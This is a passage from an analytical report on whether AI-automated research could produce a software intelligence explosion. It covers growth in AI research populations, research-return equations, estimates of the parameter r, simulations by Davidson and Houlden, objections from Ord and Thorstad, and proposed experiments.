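| Software only, open-weight models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2-fold | 1.17 |
| Slowest milestone (Cottier and colleagues) | 9-fold | 2.2 |
| Average cost per question (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| Fastest milestone (Cottier and colleagues) | 900-fold | 6.8 |

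The choice of benchmark affects all of these except the first. When Zhu removed the tests whose questions models might have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year. Unlike the ranking, the index depends on how much better one model is than another, and that gap varies from test to test.

The 3.2-fold estimate is the best of these for calculating an AI population because it tries to exclude the effects of hardware and margins. It may still be too high for research work, because benchmark questions are short and have known answers. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that open-ended work also involves retries, checks and human approval, and expected its cost to fall much more slowly.

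### Why each copy may need more compute

All these estimates hold the quality of the work fixed. In practice, companies use much of each efficiency gain to run better models, so they run fewer copies than the price trends imply.

Part of the extra cost comes from larger models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. The choice of model changes the population by a factor of 30 to 60.

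The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute, so each new copy would need about 2.2 times as much computation per token as one from the year before. That increase, about 0.8 log points, would cancel most of the 1.17 log points that software adds.

Models also write more tokens per task. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased the number of tokens faster than the price per token fell. This can be consistent with the 13-fold fall in cost per question if a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper while buyers move to models that use more tokens.

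Agents add to the total because they work in many steps. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of an industry talk, puts a typical agent task at 20 to 100 exchanges with the model. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis rebuilt its speed tests for AI chips in 2026 because its older tests used single requests of up to 8,000 tokens, while real traffic now consists largely of long sessions in which agents call tools and start more agents. Long sessions also slow the chips down, so the cost of a task can rise faster than its token count.

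The company gets abler copies for this expense, but a count of workers doesn't show that gain.

### A calculation of 25-fold growth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of growth in AI research effort. It puts growth in the compute available for running AI at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in inference efficiency at about tenfold. Together, these would increase the AI population 25-fold each year, with no change in the ability of each copy. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, so the AI increase, 2,400 percent, is roughly 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

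The first factor, 2.5, has held up well for raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. But agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, which suggests that 2.5 was too low for the kind of work researchers do.

The second factor is more doubtful. Tenfold is close to the fall in prices, which also reflects better chips and thinner margins. Better chips are already in the first factor, so using a price trend for the second counts them twice. With Gundlach and colleagues' 3.2-fold figure, the population grows about 8-fold a year if it keeps pace with raw computing power and about 15-fold if it keeps pace with agentic capacity. The 15-fold figure may still count some gains twice, because removing the fall in hardware prices does not necessarily remove the effect of faster memory. If the 13-fold fall in prices is used instead of the 3.2-fold figure, and the population keeps pace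 with raw computing power, it grows 34-fold a year.

The conclusion still holds after the correction, because even 8-fold growth is an increase of about 700 percent a year, roughly 150 times as fast as human research effort grows. The conclusion depends much more on the assumptions that AI can do the research at all and that companies will use their efficiency gains to run more copies of a model that is no better than the last.

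### One million workers after two years

Suppose a company starts with one million AI research workers, about as many as OpenAI could have run in October 2025 on 6 percent of its compute. Suppose also that the share of chips given to research stays the same, software improves 3.2-fold a year, and new chips raise inference capacity 4.6-fold a year.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the company also upgrades its models. Tokens per task double every year, an assumption made for illustration. The models also grow by a factor of the square root of five each year while the company is buying chips, but otherwise stay the same size because the company cannot keep enlarging its training runs.

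| Source of growth | After one year | After two years | After two years, with upgraded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 3.2 million | 10 million | 2.6 million |
| Chips alone | 4.6 million | 21 million | 1.1 million |
| Both | 15 million | 220 million | 11 million |

With both sources of growth, a company that keeps its old model has 20 times as many AI researchers after two years as one that upgrades. If growth comes from chips alone, upgrading uses almost all the added capacity.

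The growth from chips would continue at the same pace even if the AI researchers discovered nothing, as long as the company could keep buying chips and manufacturers could keep delivering them. A software intelligence explosion would have to rely on the growth in the first row alone, and that rate may not last once the stock of chips is fixed. The 3.2-fold yearly gain comes from a period when AI companies were hiring more researchers and giving them several times as much compute every year. If progress depended on that expansion, it would slow with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff, unless the growing number of AI researchers made up the difference.

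## The feedback loop and the condition for acceleration

Better software adds AI researchers, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Analysts compare these two effects using an equation from Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

### The research equation

The equation relates the pace of progress to the amount of research and to the progress already made:

dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^(1−β)

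A is the software level, a single number that stands for the quality of AI algorithms, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. E is effective research labour, which is human and AI research work added up in common units. The constant c only sets the scale. The other two symbols are easier to understand after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

The duplication parameter λ is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research labour rises by one percent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because some of them repeat one another's work. The difficulty parameter β is the percentage by which progress slows when the software level rises by one percent and labour stays the same. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level takes a fixed staff twice as long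 as the one before.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Progress then keeps a constant pace if the extra labour exactly makes up for the extra difficulty:

λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

Software therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. This ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 1.5 and research labour grows by 10 percent a year, software improves by about 15 percent a year.

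### When AI does all the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that doubling A doubles the research labour they supply. Then E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends only on A. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows. Since r is λ divided by β, the condition for acceleration is r > 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

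Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with a toy model in their 2025 report for Forethought. The model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The three runs in the table differ only in how many papers each further doubling takes.

| r | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
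|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.7 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 |

Progress gets harder in all three runs. After a year, efficiency has doubled three times with r at 0.63 and six times with r at 1. With r at 1.7, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are.

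Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is very roughly how much leading AI systems now improve in a year from better software and more hardware together. With r at 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. An r of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence, but they suggest that people might hold progress near a steady rate by slowing it whenever it seemed too fast and relaxing the limits afterwards.

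### How quickly the pace rises

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they get by averaging estimates for three areas of AI research. This makes r about 1.39. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes about 76 percent as long as the doubling before. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The total for nine doublings is

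4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to take a year takes about five weeks.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on λ − β and on the starting pace. In the table, r is always 1.39 and the first doubling always takes 4.5 months. Only λ changes, with β adjusted to keep r the same. The lowest λ is the central value in a simulation by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

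| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 94% | 6 years |

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the research staff would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. The figure may be so high because AI researchers were also getting much more compute in the years the estimates cover. When an estimate leaves out compute, progress that came from compute can be counted as the effect of labour, and Chan and colleagues warn that this may have made estimates of r too high.

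A faster start shortens the whole timetable. The 17-month example begins at the recent pace of progress and leaves out any jump in speed when a company adds millions of AI researchers to a staff of thousands. If that jump made the first doubling eight times as fast, all nine doublings would take about two months.

### More copies or abler copies

The condition for acceleration assumes that research labour grows in proportion to the software level (E = kA). If A measures inference efficiency, this follows almost directly from arithmetic, because doubling A doubles the number of copies.

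If A measures training efficiency, the assumption that E = kA is much less secure, because the gain may go into more capable copies rather than more copies. To keep it, an analyst has to assume that doubling training efficiency raises the workforce's productivity as much as doubling its numbers would. Chan and colleagues make this assumption and call it "potentially questionable". It could overstate the gain from training efficiency, or understate it if even an enormous number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius.

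Davidson and Houlden assume that ability is worth more. They count software as having doubled whenever an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 of these doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, which doubles their estimate of r. Only half a doubling comes from models that need less compute to run. The other one and a half are gains in ability that they convert into an equivalent number of copies, so most of the growth in research labour from better training does not come from running more copies.

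In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) prefers to separate gains in efficiency from gains in intelligence. He says a model in which only efficiency improves describes a "labour explosion" and does not model the growth of intelligence. He thinks such a model may serve as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

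### A simulation with a jump and a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden add an initial jump in the pace of progress and an upper limit on software. Their simulation begins when a company deploys AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900. The company's compute stays constant from then on. A computer runs the simulation many times, each time drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

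| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Duplication parameter, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The parameter λ in the table is p in their paper. Its value is low because it covers competition for experiment compute as well as duplicated work.

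The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold rise in labour for the same reasons. One of their methods for estimating it treats the number of researchers separately from how fast each one works. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Making each researcher 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. This effect is larger because a faster researcher needs more compute but does not duplicate a colleague's work. Together the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. If the company instead replaced each person with 900 copies working at human speed, the same formula would give only a 7.7-fold speed-up.

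Interviews with five AI researchers gave similar results. Their estimates of the total effect imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, and their estimates for separate sources of improvement imply that it would be 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 to be conservative. They note that weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by the time research is fully automated.

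The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. The researchers behind the simulation estimate that a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes the equivalent of 10²⁴ operations, and assume that the simulated AI takes 10²⁸ to train. Training could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They also expect that AI could learn far more efficiently than people, for example from better teaching material or with algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. Allowing for uncertainty in both steps, they put the total distance at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Each factor counts as one year of progress because effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year.

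As software approaches its limits, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits.

The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

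A year of AI progress means the recent yearly gain from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that gain to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

Greenblatt guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress, might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed to 30 million working at 120 times human speed. Counting only numbers and speed, its AI workforce would grow from the equivalent of 900,000 human workers to 3.6 billion. The later researchers would also be much more capable.

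In the central case, with every input at its median, the initial jump matters far more than the feedback loop. The simulation's formulas give about 26 doublings of software in the first year, or slightly more than three years of overall AI progress. The pace peaks after about three months, only 16 percent above its starting level, and after about five months it is slower than at the start. Staying at the starting pace all year would have given 32 doublings. A company could therefore get several years of progress in one year with hardly any self-sustaining acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year would usually require r to stay high for longer and the limits of software to be further away.

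Two variants make the simulation more realistic. In one, the company has to train new models from scratch and uses some of its software gains to shorten the training runs. This changes the probabilities by no more than two percentage points. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before the simulation reaches its full initial speed-up. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 percent, but Davidson and Houlden think this is probably because that variant uses more favourable values for r and for the limits of software.

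### What an infinite result means

If the software level has no ceiling, the equation for fully automated research makes it infinite at a finite date whenever r is above 1. In the 17-month example, that date comes about 19 months after the start, less than two months after progress becomes ten times as fast.

A real AI population cannot become infinite, because a fixed stock of chips performs a limited number of operations each second. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year. The equation must therefore stop being accurate at some point before it reaches infinity. It may still describe a long stretch of progress before then, just as exponential growth can describe a young population until it runs short of food.

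Ord shows that the infinite result also depends on the exact form of the equation. He lets the pace of progress, dA/dt, be any function of A and works out how A grows over time. The table gives some of his results.

| Pace of progress is proportional to | Growth of A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | Quadratic | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A·log(A) | Faster than exponential | No |
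| A^1.001 | Faster than exponential | Yes |
| A² | Faster than exponential | Yes |

In the standard equation, the pace is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a finite date. A pace proportional to A·log(A) is an intermediate case, in which growth accelerates forever but A is finite at every date. Ord thinks an AI population could behave this way if each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. He adds that duplicated work or increasing difficulty could easily upset the balance.

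These equations also treat feedback as continuous, although it takes time to turn a discovery into a better AI researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round of the loop its generation time. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so A cannot become infinite by a finite date, however much each round adds. That would require rounds to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, as they would if each took half as long as the last.

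Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened each generation, then settle into very fast exponential growth, and finally level off as software approached its limits.

The 17-month example could reach this constraint early. Its ninth doubling takes two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep to the timetable, a company would need either much shorter training runs or improvements that do not require a new run. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company whose training became 30 times as efficient could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

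A growth rate that keeps rising is not enough to show that A will become infinite at a finite date. In Ord's example, monthly growth is 10 percent, then 20, then 30. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but A would never become infinite. The distinction matters less for safety, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### A reproduction number for self-improvement

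Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how many new infections each case causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a similar idea to AI research:

R = χ·a ÷ σ

Here, *a* measures how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect dies away if R is below 1. When χ is 1, meaning nothing is lost in those steps, *a* corresponds to λ, σ corresponds to β, and R is the same as r.

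In the basic version of this model, more compute or more staff speeds up progress without changing R. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that R is above 1, and R can pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating. The length of a development cycle also limits how quickly improvements build on one another. However much research a company does, the effect of a small improvement grows at most R-fold per cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold a year.

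Burtsev intends his scenarios as illustrations of the model, not forecasts. Without feedback, AI takes 72 years to get from broad human-level ability to superintelligence. With feedback too weak for R ever to reach 1, it takes 53 years, and with the strongest feedback he considers, it takes less than six months. He also shows that R can be below 1 at every company but above 1 for the industry as a whole, if companies adopt enough of one another's improvements. An estimate based on one company's research could therefore leave out a feedback loop that runs through several companies.

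## Measuring the returns to research

No company has yet handed all of its research to AI, so nobody can observe r for a fully automated workforce. Analysts estimate it from years in which people did the research. If software improves at a constant percentage rate, the research equation reduces to a ratio of two growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

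*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which training efficiency, research staff and experiment compute all triple each year. Efficiency and research inputs then both grow by 1.10 log points a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of exactly 1, the threshold for acceleration. Analysts disagree about both actual rates by enough to put r well above or well below 1.

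### What goes into the ratio

Analysts estimate the numerator by picking a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and working out how much compute developers needed to train a model to that level in successive years. If developers need a third as much compute each year, software efficiency triples each year. For the denominator, analysts use the number of papers or authors in a field, or a company's staff numbers or research spending.

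Spending needs a correction for price changes, but no existing price index fits AI research, because compute gets cheaper every year and salaries do not. To combine several research inputs, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of the budget, which assumes that companies spend their money well. If compute takes two thirds of a well-spent budget, one percent more compute adds about two thirds of a percent to total research effort.

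Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, collect the rates for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025:

- Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 log points a year, or threefold.
- Spending on compute grew by 1.3 log points, or 3.7-fold.
- Staff grew by 0.85 log points, or 2.3-fold.
- Compute took about 67 percent of the research budget.

The last figure is the average of two readings of OpenAI's accounts for 2024. The company spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes the share of compute 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company, raises it to about 75 percent. With the average,

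growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.29. The company's r for these years can therefore fall above or below the threshold, depending on whether its compute counts as research effort.

The ratio equals r only on a steady growth path. If a company suddenly starts hiring twice as fast, its software takes time to reach the new pace, and until then the ratio is too low. In general, the ratio understates r while progress is accelerating and overstates it while progress is slowing. Ho and Whitfill assume a constant pace but consider the evidence for it weak, partly because reasoning models may have sped progress up. Data from 2026 will be even harder to use because growth has been far from steady. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had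 grown 100-fold in six months.

### The estimates

Computer chess has the best data. Stockfish is an often-updated open-source chess program, and anyone can measure how much computing each version needs to play at a given strength. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used its record from 2013 to 2024 and got an r of about 0.83. They fitted a statistical model that allows for random variation and for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network. They warn that simply dividing the growth rates would have given too high a figure.

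For AI itself, Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress per field. They combined each rate with yearly paper counts and broad prior assumptions about the parameters.

| Subject | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | – |
| Computer vision, paper counts (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, paper counts (Ho and Whitfill) | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
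| Language models, paper counts (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| OpenAI, staff and compute (Ho and Whitfill's rates) | 0.96 | – |
| Leading companies, staff and compute (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | – |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. Chan and colleagues list the three 90 percent intervals without naming the fields. The interval wholly above 1 matches Ho and Whitfill's description of their result for language models, and the other two probably follow the order in which they discuss the fields.

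*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns to efficiency alone, leaving out gains in what AI can do. Its central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The widely quoted range of 1 to 4 for r comes from Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought. They start from earlier estimates by Epoch AI, including 1.4 for computer vision, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They add a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in this very loose comparison, since most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm. Their final range also allows for gains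 missing from the efficiency data.

But this range describes a world in which compute keeps growing. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower it to between 0.5 and 2.

These estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their work and the Forethought report both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates from Epoch AI. Ho worked on both the chess study and the later paper on AI fields, which uses a method from the chess study. A flaw in that method would affect most of the estimates in the table.

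A more basic weakness is that in many fields the data are too few and too noisy to show how large an effect research has. Erdil and colleagues report that in these fields no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect, though research obviously does have one.

### How fast software improves

Ho and Whitfill's threefold yearly gain comes from a 2024 study of language models, which gave a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists newer estimates, most of them higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain, with results ranging from twofold to 50-fold across model families. Two other methods in the same study give tenfold and 20-fold. The 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' example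 comes from the sixfold figure.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. The table shows the value of r that each pace would imply if OpenAI's staff and compute grew at the rates above.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |
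| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The change from threefold to tenfold about doubles r, because the growth rate in log points goes from 1.10 to 2.30. Epoch AI expects r to rise several times over, which seems too high. Doubling r is still enough to turn a borderline case into a clear acceleration.

The rate of efficiency gains matters more than any other input. Tadepalli ran a simulation in which he drew every uncertain quantity at random, and 49 percent of the runs produced a software intelligence explosion. That share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest. He calculates that learning this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24 percent.

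### Errors that make r too high

Estimates based only on papers or staff credit people with progress that came from the growth of compute. As a simple correction, Ho and Whitfill assume that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute, and multiply r by labour's share of the budget, about one third. This brings all their central estimates below 1. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, although the top of its interval would still be just above 1. Eth and Davidson only halve r. The right size for the correction depends on how well labour can replace compute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get conflicting answers from two versions of their model.

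Some inventions also save more compute in larger models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs, the standard design for language models until the late 2010s, and small transformers, the design almost all current language models use. The transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTMs when trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many operations.

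When extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the combined gain from this and later inventions exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the move to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training data. Researchers had to make each discovery only once, but measured efficiency kept rising afterward because companies trained larger models. An estimate that divides efficiency growth by the growth in researchers treats those later gains as new discoveries. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips could not count on such gains from larger models.

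The experiments behind this result used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates across a factor of 100,000. Better training data may explain much of the measured progress instead. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its article appeared without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale. AI researchers could perhaps keep improving data without larger training runs, and the bias is smaller to the extent that they can.

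### Errors that make r too low

Most estimates of software progress cover the first phase of training and largely leave out post-training, the later work that teaches a model to reason, follow instructions or use tools. According to Forethought, a single post-training method often improves performance in its area as much as using five times the training compute would. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold gain on some tests to early reasoning models.

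OpenAI's staff includes the people who work on post-training, so the ratio includes their effort but not the gains they produce. Anthropic once informally estimated that post-training makes models three times as efficient each year. If that held for OpenAI, its r would double, from 0.96 to 1.9. But Anthropic did not explain the estimate, and some of the newer figures for training efficiency already include part of these gains, so doubling r on top of a sixfold or tenfold trend would count that part twice.

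Ho and Whitfill suspect that their measures of research input grow too fast, which would also make their estimates of r too low. Language models use ideas from outside language research, such as the residual connection, a shortcut that carries information past a layer of the network and that draws heavily on work in computer vision. OpenAI likewise uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including these inputs would lower the growth rate in the denominator and so raise r.

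### Errors that could go either way

Another reason counts of papers and authors are poor measures of labour is that nobody knows where to draw the boundary of a field. If neighbouring fields that contribute ideas have grown faster than the field itself, leaving them out makes r too high. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, when they wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. Erdil and colleagues recount that they gave up because the fall came from generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not assemble a record of all the relevant research.

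The data also measure training efficiency, while the size of an AI population depends on inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for both. Price data for open-weight models suggest a 3.2-fold yearly gain from software. Combined with OpenAI's rates of input growth, that would give an r of 1.02, close to the result for training, but the price trend is very uncertain.

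### A duplication parameter above 1

Chan and colleagues' example uses a λ of 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. This value conflicts with studies of other kinds of research. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Sequeira and Neves, which pooled many estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, as one would expect if researchers often repeat one another's work.

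Another reason to distrust the figure is that the data barely constrain λ on its own. One average rate of progress and one rate of input growth determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits a steady path exactly as well as 0.70 with 0.505. To separate them, an analyst needs to see how progress responds when research effort changes abruptly, which a single average cannot show. Ho and Whitfill accept that their separate values are unrealistic but hope that the ratio is about right.

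That helps little with forecasts of how quickly progress accelerates, such as Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months for the pace to rise tenfold, because those forecasts depend on the separate values. Tadepalli avoids an implausibly high λ by capping it at 1.

### Does growing difficulty defeat the explosion?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion fails because discoveries get harder to make. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface go first and each later catch takes longer. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

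Computer chips seem to be an even more troubling example, because they are closely related to AI. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years only because the industry put in vastly more labour and capital. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, since the difficulty lies in the problem, not in who works on it. Even a slow decline would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

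The premise is right, and the growth models already include it as β. The outcome depends on how fast difficulty grows compared with the workforce, and the chip record is surprisingly favourable. Over those 43 years, chips doubled about 21.5 times while research input rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. Forethought reports similar values, around 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though it warns that both may be too high. So an 18-fold fall in productivity is compatible with returns far above the threshold. The chip comparison is somewhat too favourable, because Bloom and colleagues measured spending on equipment as well as on people, whereas a software explosion has to rely on more labour alone.

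Each doubling of software takes more labour than the last, but the workforce also grows, so the rising labour requirement alone does not settle the matter in Thorstad's favour. Suppose that two copies do exactly twice the work of one. If r is 1.39, then after ten doublings the next takes about 146 times as much labour as the first, but there are 1,024 times as many copies, so progress is about seven times as fast as at the start. If r is 0.83, the value for chess, the next doubling takes about 4,200 times as much labour, and progress is about a quarter as fast as at the start.

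Thorstad's objection is stronger against the claim that an explosion would go very far. He disputes that machines will become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require r to stay above 1 for a long time. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall below 1. The historical estimates average over past progress, during which compute was growing, and they give little idea of when that fall would come.

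### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from the existing records, and that experiments would now add more.

They would like researchers to measure how much software progress comes from better data by training models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data. Existing studies infer this from published models, which differ in many ways at once.

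A second experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to research teams and compare how many improvements each team finds. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, growth in compute would explain little of past progress, and estimates that count only people would need little correction. If the small-budget teams found almost no improvements, r with fixed chips would be much lower than past progress suggests.

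They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. A full test needs as much compute as the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

Randomised trials of this kind are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could vary the amount of AI labour on a project instead of the number of people. It would be even cheaper for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

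## Whether more copies can stand in for abler ones

The estimates of r treat research labour as a single sum, E in the research equation, so ten researchers who each do a tenth of an expert's work count as one expert. If that were right, an AI company could make up for any lack of ability by running more copies. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and it's hard to disagree. A thousand students can run more experiments than ten, but that doesn't help if none of them would think of the right experiment.

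### Where numbers do help

Many weak researchers can replace an abler one if each sometimes succeeds and it is easy to test which attempts worked. Suppose a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a useful change to a program on each try. If the tries are independent, 1,000 of them have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and 5,000 have a chance of more than 99 percent. But if each copy has no chance of success, adding copies doesn't help. And because copies run from the same weights, they may all miss the same idea.

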